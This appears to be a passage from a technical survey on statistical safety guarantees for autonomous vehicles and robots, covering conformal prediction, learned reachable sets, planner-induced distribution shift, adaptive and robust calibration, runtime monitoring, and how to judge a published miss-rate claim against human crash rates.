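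The comparison used a simulated F-16 aircraft, which had to stay above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. At step 80 of 150, the software used 700 calibration runs to estimate a lower bound on the final score that was meant to hold 95% of the time. The direct method's bound was close to the true score and held in 93.4% of 500 repeats, a shortfall that chance could explain. The bound from calibrated regions was much looser and held far more than 95% of the time. But it shows which future moment and which part of the rule cause the problem, so it may be more useful to a robot that has to choose between braking and changing course.

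A robot could use such a bound to trigger an emergency stop. The guarantee applies to one checking time chosen in advance, so a robot that checks continuously needs a score equal to the largest error over all the checks. The guarantee also applies only to runs like those in the calibration data. If none of those runs included an emergency stop, the bound doesn't apply to what happens after one.

### Verifying learned reachable sets

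A single failure rate for all scenarios does not tell a controller which situations to stay out of. Engineers use *reachability analysis* for this. A *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which a system will enter an unsafe region within a given time, whatever its controls do. To find it, they calculate a value for each state x,

V(x) = max over controls of ( min over time of l(x(t)) ),

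where l is the safety margin, such as the distance between two cars minus the distance at which they collide. If V(x) is zero or negative, even the best controls can't prevent a collision, so x belongs to the tube.

The standard calculation works through a grid of states. Three cars, each with two position coordinates and a heading, require a grid of about 2 × 10¹⁵ points at 50 points per variable. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five variables. DeepReach, an earlier program that Bansal helped develop, avoids the grid by training a neural network to approximate V. But the network makes mistakes, including rating some unsafe states as safe.

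Lin and Bansal check the network by simulation. Their candidate safe set contains all the states with a learned value above some level. They sample N of these states and run the learned controller from each. If k runs fail, the unsafe share of the set is at most the ε for which Φ(ε, k, N) = β. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance of an unrepresentative sample is negligible.

The previous method allowed no failures. With 3,684,118 samples, it could certify that at most 0.001% of a set was unsafe, but if there were a few unsafe states, the set had to be shrunk until it contained none of them. For three simulated cars, allowing up to 0.026% of the set to be unsafe increased the volume of the verified set from 0.56 to 0.81.

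Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, penalising overoptimistic values 1,000 times as heavily as overcautious ones. With a limit of 0.01% on the unsafe share, the verified volume for the three cars rose from 0.782 to 0.800. For a rocket that had to reach a landing zone, it rose from 0.334 to 0.366. When they added no-go zones beside the landing zone, no set from the original network met the limit, but the retrained network produced one with a volume of 0.19.

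In the car example, the controller steers all three cars, so there is no uncontrolled agent. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances, which could represent other drivers, to future work.

Lin and Bansal also give a conformal version of the bound, in which the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Here they make the mistake described earlier of letting the observed number of failures set the error level, an objection Dietrich and colleagues also raise. In addition, the candidate set is fixed before the test, so its safe share is a single unknown number with no distribution.

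This matters most for Lin and Bansal's average guarantee, under which the safe share is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). A set in which 2% of states are unsafe has a 13% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, and the formula would then give a safe share of at least 99%.

The high-confidence figures still hold despite the objection, because the holdout method gives exactly the same formula for a fixed set. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) notes that this method works for any kind of estimated reachable set, including one from a neural network. Testing several candidates on the same samples and choosing the largest that passes requires a correction, but with β at 10⁻¹⁶, even a million candidates would raise the chance of error only to 10⁻¹⁰.

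A more serious limitation is that the bound depends on how the test states were sampled. A learned value function is most likely to be wrong near the edge of the safe set. A car in dense traffic may spend much of its time there, so it could meet unsafe states far more often than they appear in random samples from the whole set.

### Refining a global bound locally

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, concentrate their testing near that edge. Their method first builds a cautious safe set before the system starts, then tries to extend it as the system moves:

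1. Sample pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same controls to both, and record the largest separation at each time step.
2. Certify a starting state if its simulated run would still reach the goal safely after allowing for these separations.
3. When the system leaves the certified set, place a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulate runs from random states in the ball.
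4. If any run fails, shrink the ball to exclude the nearest failure and test again with new samples. Accept the ball once a whole batch succeeds.

A learned controller operates inside the certified regions. Outside them, a slower planner takes over and steers towards the nearest one.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first. The state has 12 variables, far too many for a grid. Across 500 starting positions, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives, including the learned controller alone and the planner alone.

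Each batch had only 158 samples, compared with Lin and Bansal's 3.7 million, because Smith and colleagues accepted a 10% failure rate with 99.9% confidence. For a fixed ball, the local bound is tighter than they state, since the exact formula gives 4.3% at the same confidence after 158 runs without a failure. They leave the effect of repeated attempts to future work, but the union bound covers it, and allowing up to ten batches raises the bound to 5.7%.

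The global bound is weaker than stated. Smith and colleagues set a limit on the separation at each time step that has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, but certifying a run requires the limits to hold at every step simultaneously. Fitting the limits for 30 steps as one random convex program, with the same samples, gives a bound of about 30% on the chance that at least one limit fails.

The software attempted local refinement at 47% of time steps and used the fallback planner at 38%. This suggests that refinement certified about 9% of all time steps that the global set had left out. The whole calculation took an average of 126 milliseconds on a powerful workstation, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control decisions, so it would need to be faster for use on a real drone.

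Smith and colleagues state that neither bound covers the states the drone encounters in flight. Each bound applies only to its own sampling distribution, so the evidence that switching between controllers helps comes from the race results, not the theorems.

### Feeding perception errors into a symbolic verifier

If engineers know a vehicle's equations of motion, they can use them in place of some of the sampling. A *symbolic verifier* is a program that calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the vehicle can reach, given limits on its starting state and on any errors. It can work with a limit on the error in a camera's position estimates, though it can't model the camera pixel by pixel.

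*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set the limit on perception error. Earlier methods, such as the weighted scores of Cleaveland and colleagues, let the limit vary with time. Waite and colleagues let it vary with the vehicle's state, because errors often depend on conditions such as motion blur at high speed.

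Suppose position errors reach 0.1 metres at low speed and 0.5 metres at high speed, and cars speed up at different times in different runs. A limit that depends only on time may have to be 0.5 metres at nearly every step, because some car is usually going fast. A limit that depends on speed is 0.1 metres whenever the car is provably slow. The difference grows over a run, since the verifier enlarges its set at each step and carries the extra size forward.

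The method has four steps:

1. Record N runs with the controller that the vehicle will use, including the true states.
2. Divide the possible states into M regions.
3. For each region, score every run by its largest perception error there, and calibrate a limit with a target of α/M.
4. Run the verifier with those limits.

By the union bound, all the limits hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. When they hold, the calculated sets contain the true state at every step. With a total target of 5%, five regions need at least 99 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single limit. Using too many regions makes the limits larger again, because each limit has to meet a stricter target.

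Waite and colleagues choose the regions by optimisation, giving more weight to states that the vehicle visits often. One version also multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each time step, so an error at step 20 counts 12% as much as one at the start. This makes sense because early errors affect all later sets. The engineer should choose the regions using separate data.

They tested the method on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. In both cases, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those computed with limits that vary by time.

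The extension lets some regions have stricter targets than others, provided that the total stays at α. When the calculated set overlaps two regions, or the controller could be in either of two modes, the verifier must follow each possibility separately, and the number of branches can grow until the calculation becomes impractical. In the extension, Geng and colleagues also merge branches whose sets overlap, which makes the sets somewhat larger but lets the calculation finish.

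As published, the method limits errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own state. A planner operating around people would also need a prediction set for each person, and the two sources of error would have to share the total α.

### What sampling cannot recover

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows why recovering a reachable set from samples, without equations of motion, is much harder than limiting a miss rate. An estimated set can contain 99.9% of a pedestrian's future positions, a miss rate of only 0.1%, and still be wrong by 10 metres because it leaves out a strip of road that far away where the pedestrian ends up once in 1,000 cases.

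The usual measure of such an error is the *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. A low miss rate limits this distance only under extra conditions. Liu and colleagues assume that the set of starting states has no thin spikes, that the sampling covers every part of it, and that the distance between nearby paths grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T, where L is a constant of the system.

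Even then, the number of samples grows exponentially with both the number of state variables n and the time T. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, r the required accuracy and δ the permitted chance of failure. If the number of samples is below

(e^(LT)·R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

then every estimator based on independent samples fails on at least one system in the class with probability greater than δ. They also prove that a number growing at nearly the same rate is enough to come within r of every reachable point.

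With four state variables, R/r = 10, LT = 1 and δ = 1%, the minimum is about 67,000 samples. Doubling the time T raises it to 3.6 million, and doubling the number of variables instead raises it to 2.3 billion. By contrast, bounding a fixed system's failure rate at 1% takes 459 failure-free runs, regardless of the number of variables.

These are worst-case figures, and a particular system may need far fewer samples. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose each new starting state based on earlier results. In experiments that included a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues found that such methods needed fewer samples, but that the number still grew at a similar rate as variables were added.

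An engineer who only needs to know how often a robot comes too close to someone can score complete runs without knowing the shape of the reachable set. But a planner that treats everything outside an estimated set as safe depends on that shape. If the estimate leaves out a strip of road where the pedestrian occasionally goes, the planner may direct the car through it.

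## When people react or conditions change

The cameras above US-101 recorded drivers responding to other human drivers. A car whose planner avoids whole prediction sets may leave larger gaps and brake earlier than a person would, and nearby drivers will respond to that. The car then meets cases from a different distribution than the calibration cases, so neither form of guarantee applies. The planner itself causes this shift, but rain, denser traffic or a different city can also cause one.

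### How a planner changes its own data

Suppose a shuttle drives over the same pedestrian crossing every day. Its forecaster assumes that people walk straight ahead, and its planner stays outside a circle around each forecast position. The circle's radius r should be large enough to contain 90% of forecast errors. But people step aside when the shuttle passes close to them, so the errors depend on r. Suppose the radius that would contain 90% of them is

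1.5 − 0.5r metres.

The engineer starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres. At that distance people hardly react, and 0.5 metres appears to be enough based on the data. At 0.5 metres the shuttle passes much closer, people step aside, and the radius needed is 1.25 metres. The next recalibration sets the radius to 1.25 metres, people react less again, and so on. The table compares this recalibration with a corrected update, explained below.

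| Round | Radius, plain recalibration | Radius needed | Radius, corrected update | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 1.25 m | 1.06 m | 0.97 m |
| 2 | 1.25 m | 0.88 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 3 | 0.88 m | 1.06 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

With plain recalibration, the radius approaches 1 metre, where the radius used equals the radius needed, but the circle is too small in rounds 1 and 3. If people reacted strongly enough that each extra metre of radius changed the errors by more than a metre, the radius would swing more widely each round.

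### Correcting the radius before each update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) accounts in advance for how people will react to a new plan. If a pedestrian with the same intentions would follow paths never more than M metres apart under the old and new plans, the forecast error grows by at most M, and so does every percentile of the errors. The new radius therefore has to be at least the recalibrated value q plus M.

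The difficulty is that M depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. Suppose that changing the radius by 1 metre moves the pedestrian by at most κ metres. The new radius r′ then has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

If κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is

- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q ≤ r, so the radius shrinks only part of the way to q;
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q > r, so the radius grows past q.

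The corrected column in the table uses κ = 0.6, slightly more than the true 0.5. Every radius in it is large enough.

This is a high-confidence guarantee, and it covers one round at a time. The engineer must know an initial radius that is already safe, have a valid κ, and fix the vehicle's whole sequence of controls before each run, so the vehicle can't respond to what it senses on the way. Each round also needs its own data. The tests with a simulated car and pedestrian used 1,000 runs per round, a 90% target and 95% confidence. Over 20 rounds, a 5% chance of failure in each could add up to 100%. Dividing the 5% among the rounds keeps the total to at most 5% and raises the threshold only a little, from the 62nd largest error in each round to the 46th.

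Finding κ is harder. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula from limits on how sharply the vehicle and the pedestrian can respond, but the value it gives grows exponentially with the length of the run. For their five-second car test, the formula gives a bound of about 190 metres of pedestrian movement for each 1 m/s change in the car's velocity, even if the two always stay 0.8 metres apart. The simulated car can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 m/s, so two pedestrian paths can differ by only about 10 metres. The researchers suggest estimating κ from data instead, which adds another chance of error to the guarantee.

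In the car test, the corrected update reduced the radius to about 0.78 metres while the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region stayed at the 90% target. With plain recalibration, that share fell to almost zero in the early rounds before recovering. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and almost no paths stayed inside the region.

In a second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1 metre after five, and a score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The test used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3. That limit is needed because the rule for growing the radius can overshoot. While the radius only shrinks, any κ below 1 is enough, which may be why the test worked.

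The drone results are weaker evidence of safety. No version of the method had a collision, even without the correction, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The calibration also computed a 90% threshold for each drone separately and used the largest of the five. That limits misses to 10% for each drone, but the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 50%. Scoring each run by its worst error over all five drones would fix this.

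### Iterating until the behaviour settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* accepts that the early rounds have no guarantee and looks for the point where recalibrating no longer changes anything. The procedure is:

1. Drive with no margin for forecast errors and record K runs.
2. Calibrate a margin q̂ for each forecast step from those runs.
3. Move the margins part of the way, to (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where γ is a smoothing setting between 0 and 1.
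4. Drive with the new margins, record K more runs, and repeat until the margins barely change.

The convergence proof uses a bound on how much people's behaviour changes when the margins change, and another on how much the calibrated margins change when behaviour does. If the product of the two bounds is less than 1, each round brings the system closer to a single stable point, where the ordinary guarantee holds.

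The second sensitivity may be much larger than 1, the study's proposed upper bound under mild conditions. The study measures changes in behaviour by the *1-Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly the average distance by which outcomes move. If 1% of pedestrians move by 2 metres, this average is only 2 centimetres, but the 99th percentile of the errors can change by 2 metres.

Smoothing can help when the condition fails. Suppose each extra metre of margin reduces the margin needed by 1.2 metres. Without smoothing, the difference between the margin and its stable value changes sign and grows by 20% each round. With γ = 0.8, each round multiplies the difference by −0.76, so it shrinks towards zero. If extra margin instead makes people harder to predict, and each metre raises the margin needed by 1.2 metres, smoothing can't help. The margins keep growing for any γ above zero.

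In the tests, two or three simulated vehicles crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. Only one vehicle used margins in the two-vehicle tests, while all three did in the three-vehicle tests. A run succeeded if the controlled vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| Method | Success, two vehicles | Misses (target 15%) | Success, three vehicles | Misses (target 10%) |
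|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The same calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it missed four times as often as intended. An engineer therefore can't assume that adding caution makes the old calibration safe.

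The study's headline improvement of up to 9.6% is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97.0% (8.5 percentage points). It came from retraining the forecaster in every round as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration in the three-vehicle case, and its margins began to swing again when the procedure ran past its stopping point.

The intermediate rounds can be dangerous. With two vehicles, the collision rate rose from zero to 6.5% in the second round before falling again. This procedure belongs in a simulator or on a closed track. The corrected radius update, by contrast, is meant to keep each round safe.

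### Error bounds that depend on the plan

Both methods above need new data after every change of plan. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead give the forecaster the vehicle's planned controls as input, so it can predict that a pedestrian will wait for a fast car and walk in front of a slow one. They divide the possible inputs into regions and calibrate an error bound for each one.

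Within a region, the inputs may still be distributed differently from the calibration data, for example if the planner drives mostly at the upper end of a speed range. Wang and colleagues bound the effect using the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They assume that the error distribution changes by at most L in this distance for each unit of change in the input. In a region of diameter Δ, the error distributions in calibration and planning then differ by at most ρ = LΔ. A miss is an event, so its probability rises by at most ρ, and calibrating for a miss rate of ε − ρ keeps the true rate at or below ε.

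For example, if L is 0.05 per m/s and each region spans 1 m/s, then ρ is 5 percentage points, and a 15% target requires calibrating at 10%. Using smaller regions reduces the correction but leaves fewer cases in each region. The method also needs L to be small, which is doubtful where a pedestrian switches abruptly from waiting to crossing. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate, larger L for such regions.

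The error bound jumps whenever the plan moves into a new region, so a standard optimiser can't handle it. Their planner works in two loops:

1. Start from a cautious plan that satisfies its own bounds.
2. Hold the bounds fixed and improve the plan by solving a series of convex approximations.
3. Look up the bounds for the improved plan.
4. If the plan violates them, return the previous plan. If it satisfies them and none of the bounds has fallen, return the improved plan.
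5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the improvement becomes negligible.

A remaining statistical weakness is that the optimiser chooses a plan after seeing the bounds, so it will tend to favour regions whose bounds came out too low by chance. The effect is probably small with 200,000 calibration cases. High-confidence bounds that hold for all regions at once would remove it.

The tests simulated a car driving over a zebra crossing, with 200 runs in each setting. With nine pedestrians, the new method succeeded in every run and averaged 7.4 m/s, while an adaptive method described below succeeded in 93.5% of runs and averaged 6.4 m/s. With wind resistance included, both methods succeeded in every run, but the new one was still faster. In a separate test, ignoring the shift (L = 0) gave a collision rate of about 3.5%, and raising L reduced it to 0.3%.

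The safety target was loose, allowing a 15% chance of a violation at each time step. Planning was also slow, taking 105 to 117 milliseconds on average in the simpler setting, although the car needed a new control every 100 milliseconds.

### Adjusting the set after every error

When conditions change from outside, nobody may know in advance what will change or by how much. An alternative is to watch the errors and keep adjusting the radius. Suppose the software adds a metres after a miss and subtracts b metres otherwise. If misses occur at the target rate ε, the radius should stay level on average, so εa has to equal (1 − ε)b. Setting a = η(1 − ε) and b = ηε achieves this for any step size η. Both cases fit in one formula,

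q_{t+1} = q_t + η(m_t − ε),

where m_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and η = 0.5 metres, a miss widens the radius by 47.5 centimetres and every other step narrows it by 2.5.

The long-run bound follows from adding up the changes over T steps:

q_{T+1} − q₁ = η(m₁ + … + m_T − εT).

Dividing by ηT gives

average miss rate = ε + (q_{T+1} − q₁)/(ηT).

The radius can't grow forever. If errors never exceed B metres, a radius of B or more can't miss, so it shrinks at the next step. The radius therefore never exceeds B + η(1 − ε), and if it starts at zero or above,

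average miss rate ≤ ε + (B + η)/(ηT).

This holds for every possible sequence of errors and requires no probabilistic assumptions, such as exchangeability. With B = 5 metres and the values above, the average is at most 6.1% over 1,000 steps and 27% over 50 steps.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. Their version adjusts the target miss rate instead of the radius and recomputes the threshold from past scores. If repeated misses push the target to zero or below, the prediction set becomes infinite.

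Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, with a separate update for each number of steps ahead. A forecast ten steps ahead can only be checked ten steps later, so the sets for distant times adjust late. In Wang and colleagues' tests of this method, the error bounds did not change during the first ten steps of a run.

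### Why a long-run average does not limit the next miss

A prediction rule can have an average miss rate of 5% and still be useless. For example, a rule could use the entire plane as its prediction set 95% of the time and the empty set the other 5%. Its miss rate would be exactly 5%, but the chance of a miss at any given moment would be either zero or one.

The adaptive rule can behave in a similar way. Suppose a robot spends 20 seconds in a quiet corridor and updates the radius ten times a second. If no forecast misses, the radius shrinks by 5 metres over those 200 steps, or until it is about as small as the tiny errors in the corridor. When the robot turns into a busy hall, the first forecasts will probably miss. With η = 0.5 metres and errors of up to 5 metres, it may take 11 misses in a row before the radius is large enough. A collision could easily happen during that second or so, yet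 the average miss rate over the whole run would still be close to its target.

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, simulated pedestrians crossing the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s, whereas those in training had walked at around 1 m/s. For forecasts one step ahead, circles of adaptive size that were meant to contain 90% of positions contained 88% at step 10, 52% at step 40, and 91% at step 80.

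Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses. For each person, the software adds up the squares and products of past forecast errors to find the direction in which the forecaster is usually wrong, then stretches the ellipse that way. An adaptive update with several competing step sizes controls the overall size. At step 40, the ellipses contained 74% of positions and had about half the area of the circles.

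The robot's learned controller, which was penalised in training for entering the sets, collided in 21.4% of crossing-flow episodes, compared with 25.5% when it was trained the same way with circles. The better shapes helped, but coverage still fell well below 90% when the robot needed it most. Li and colleagues also limited the size of the sets, to a radius of 1 metre for circles, to leave the robot room to move. With that limit, the long-run proof no longer applies, because it relies on the set growing until the misses stop.

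Guo and colleagues let the sets grow without bound. Their update adds a second term that depends on the total surplus of misses so far. As the surplus approaches a limit, this term goes to infinity and forces the next forecast to be a hit. In the proof, they account for the delay by comparing each error with the radius issued with that forecast.

However, the limit on the surplus itself grows with time, so the guarantee tightens very slowly. The excess over the target miss rate is at most about

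πC/(2 ln T)

after T steps, where C is a setting that controls how early the extra term takes over. With C = 1, the bound is 23 percentage points above the target after 1,000 steps and still 11 above it after a million, or 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller C tightens the bound but makes infinite sets more frequent.

In simulations with eight pedestrians moving in random directions, a planner using the 2023 adaptive method reached its goal in only 20% of runs, because the method's prediction sets repeatedly became infinite and left the planner no path. With the new update, the planner reached its goal in every run and took half as long, but it collided in 20% of runs. With only 10 runs in each setting, even zero collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 37% at 99% confidence.

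### Preparing for a stated amount of change

*Robust conformal prediction* enlarges the set in advance so that the guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. What this requires depends on how the engineer measures distance:

- With total variation, a share ρ of cases may behave in any way at all. The engineer calibrates for a miss rate of ε − ρ.
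- With the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, every score may grow by up to w. The engineer adds w to the threshold.
- With the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*, a share ρ may behave in any way and the rest may grow by up to w, so the engineer makes both changes.

In the earlier example of 19 pedestrian forecasts, the radius for a 10% target was 1.34 metres. If every error may grow by 0.3 metres, the radius becomes 1.64 metres. If 5% of pedestrians may do anything, the engineer has to calibrate for a 5% target, and the radius becomes 2.05 metres. If 6% may do anything, the calibration target falls to 4%. Nineteen cases are too few for that target, so the radius is infinite.

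More data would solve that problem, but no amount of calibration data gives a finite prediction set if the share of people behaving in unknown ways is at least as large as the target miss rate. With a 1% target, the set can therefore be finite only if fewer than 1% of people behave in unknown ways.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the stated distance. *When Environments Shift* gives several ways to choose that distance. The engineer can treat it as an adjustable safety factor, estimate it from a few trajectories recorded in the new conditions, or, if no such data exist, estimate it by combining recordings from the most similar known conditions. None of these methods reliably reveals rare behaviour. If 1% of people in a new city do something unfamiliar, there is a 60% chance that 50 recorded trajectories include no example of it.

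The same 2026 study reduces the distance by preparing for new environments with a generative model. It assumes that one measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how conditions differ. The method has four steps:

1. Record forecast errors under several values of that quantity.
2. Train a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to produce realistic errors for any given value.
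3. In use, measure the quantity for a short time and generate calibration scores to match.
4. Enlarge the resulting threshold to allow for the difference between the generated scores and real ones.

The last step matters because generated scores contain no new information about people, so the result is only as accurate as the model, however many scores an engineer generates.

The study tested the method in a simulated corridor with two other agents, under ten sets of conditions, five of which the model had not seen in training. It measured how fast the agents moved sideways. With a 90% target, thresholds from one fixed set of conditions often led to violations when the robot followed a single plan without updating it. Generated scores without the enlargement also led to some violations. With the enlargement, the robot stayed safe in nearly every run under all ten sets of conditions.

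One version enlarged the threshold using a theoretical limit on the diffusion model's error. That limit applies to the *2-Wasserstein distance*, a root-mean-square measure, while the enlarged threshold uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which depends on the largest change. The 2-Wasserstein distance can be small even when the ∞-Wasserstein distance is large. The other version estimated the distance from test data in the new conditions, so it still needed some recordings.

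Generating 500 to 1,000 scores and planning took up to half a second per step, but the simulated steps were an eighth of a second long. An engineer could generate the scores beforehand for a range of values, and the robot could use the scores for the nearest value while driving. The study leaves people's reactions to the robot to future work.

### Adjusting the planner's caution directly

An adaptive prediction set grows after harmless misses as well as dangerous ones. *Conformal decision theory*, which Jordan Lekeufack, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues presented in 2024, does without prediction sets. It adjusts a setting λ that makes the planner more cautious, such as the distance it keeps from people or the weight it gives to avoiding them. Written so that a larger λ means more caution, the update is

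λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − ε),

where ℓ_t is the loss that the vehicle experienced at step t, between 0 and 1, and ε is now the target for the average loss.

The proof adds up the changes as before, but it needs a different reason why λ can't grow forever. It assumes that there is some level λ_safe at which the planner is cautious enough to keep the loss at or below ε. Once λ reaches that level, it stops rising, so it never exceeds λ_safe + η, and

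average loss ≤ ε + (λ_safe + η − λ₁)/(ηT).

The full theorem also allows for the planner needing several steps at the safe level before the loss falls, which adds to the bound.

Suppose λ is the distance in metres that a robot adds to its normal clearance, and the loss is 1 at any step when someone is within half a metre and 0 otherwise. With a 2% target and η = 0.5, each step with a loss of 1 adds 49 centimetres to λ, and each step with a loss of 0 removes 1 centimetre. If λ starts at 1 metre and nobody comes within half a metre when λ is 3 metres or more, then someone is that close in at most 2.5% of the first 1,000 steps.

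This approach handles people's reactions well because it measures losses while the planner is in control. If extra clearance encourages people to cut in front of the robot, the losses will reflect it. But people's behavior can also break the assumption about λ_safe. In a packed corridor, people may brush past a robot however cautious it is, and λ then grows without limit. The method also adjusts only after losses occur, so the loss should measure tolerable events, such as close passes or hard braking, rather than collisions. The bound again applies to the long-run average loss.

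### Signs of a broken guarantee and when to hand over

Each kind of failure leaves a different pattern in the vehicle's records, provided the software stores every forecast with the set it issued and later compares the forecast with what the person did.

| Failure | What the records show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| People react to a new planner | Misses rise just after a software change, mainly among people near the vehicle | Restore the old planner together with its thresholds |
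| Recalibration overshoots | The radius swings up and down from round to round | Smooth the updates or use the corrected rule |
| Outside conditions have changed | Misses rise among near and distant people alike | Switch to robust sets and collect new data |
| The adaptive update is too slow | Several misses in a row while the radius grows | Slow down until the misses stop |
| The set has reached its size limit | Misses continue while the radius stays constant | Hand over to the fallback controller |
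| The sets block every path | No plan passes the safety check | Hand over to the fallback controller |

People too far away to notice the vehicle are a useful comparison group. If forecasts remain as accurate as before for them but get worse for people nearby, the vehicle is probably causing the change.

Counting misses takes some care. One person's misses tend to occur together, so the monitor should count people, not time steps. Checking the count repeatedly also creates false alarms, and a running product can control them. Suppose the guarantee allows misses for 1% of people, and the engineer wants to know if the rate has risen to 5%:

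1. Start the product at 1.
2. Multiply it by 5 when a person's path leaves the set (5% divided by 1%) and by 0.96 when it doesn't (95% divided by 99%).
3. If the product falls below 1, reset it to 1.
4. Raise the alarm when it reaches 1,000.

If the guarantee still holds for each new person, false alarms will be at least 1,000 people apart on average. Five misses close together are enough to raise the alarm. If the miss rate has risen to 5%, the alarm comes after roughly 170 people. This is soon enough to take a fleet out of service, but far too late to protect any individual person.

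Protecting the next person requires rules that take effect within a single encounter. The vehicle should hand over as soon as someone nearby leaves their prediction set, since the guarantee for that encounter has already failed. It should also hand over when a measured condition, such as traffic density or walking speed, is outside the range in the calibration data. In both cases, the handover must leave enough time to act. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If it makes ten forecasts a second and waits for three misses before braking, it travels another 3 metres.

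Switching to the fallback controller also changes the policy, and a driver close behind will react when the car ahead brakes hard. The engineer therefore has to test the fallback in separate runs that start from the situations in which the planner would hand over control. On a highway, slowing gradually in lane may be safer than stopping as fast as possible.

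## Judging a claimed safety figure

Chen and colleagues published a miss rate of at most 0.039%, with 99% confidence, for their largest calibration set. An assessor needs to answer five questions before comparing a figure like this with a crash rate or with another product's figure.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer for the highway study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of what? | The exact definition of a miss or failure | The predictor rejects the base trajectory nearest to the driver's path |
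| Per what unit? | The length of a case and the number of predictions per hour | One three-second prediction for one vehicle |
| Over which population? | Where, when and from whom the cases came, with results for each group | Drivers on 640 metres of US-101 during 45 minutes of one morning |
| With what confidence? | The form of guarantee, and the numbers of independent cases, thresholds and discards | 99% over the draw of the calibration set, if all 63,786 segments are independent |
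| Under which policy? | The software version that was driving during data collection | None, since human drivers were responding to other human drivers |

The answer about policy can rule a figure out immediately if the manufacturer has changed the planner since calibration.

### From a miss rate to misses per hour

An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. At 0.039% per window, the predictor may miss 0.47 times an hour for each vehicle it tracks, or about once every two hours. At 60 mph, that is one miss every 128 miles. With seven neighbouring vehicles, the figure rises to 3.3 misses an hour, or one every 18 minutes. This conversion doesn't require independence between windows, because averages add up even when misses tend to occur together.

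The measured miss rate of 0.016% gives a lower figure, about one miss every five hours for each tracked vehicle.

The conversion depends on how often the software makes predictions. If it makes a new three-second prediction ten times a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, and the same bound allows 14 misses an hour per tracked vehicle. Many of these would come from the same event, because one unexpected lane change can cause dozens of overlapping predictions to miss. A manufacturer should state whether its figure counts predictions or separate events.

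### Working backwards from a death rate

Chen and colleagues compare their result with human drivers, who they say typically cause one death per 100 million miles. This rate is still close to the US average. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026) and 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

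Driving 100 million miles at 60 mph takes 1.67 million hours, or two billion three-second windows. One event in that distance is therefore a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per window, and the published miss rate is 780,000 times higher.

Suppose an engineer wanted to certify a miss rate that low with 99% confidence, using one threshold that admits every calibration case. The number of independent windows has to satisfy

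(1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰)ᴺ ≤ 0.01,

which gives N of about 9.2 billion. That is 7.7 million hours of driving, or 460 million miles. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 320 days to collect the data, and longer in practice because windows from the same drive are not independent. With 17 separate thresholds, the requirement rises to about 56 billion windows.

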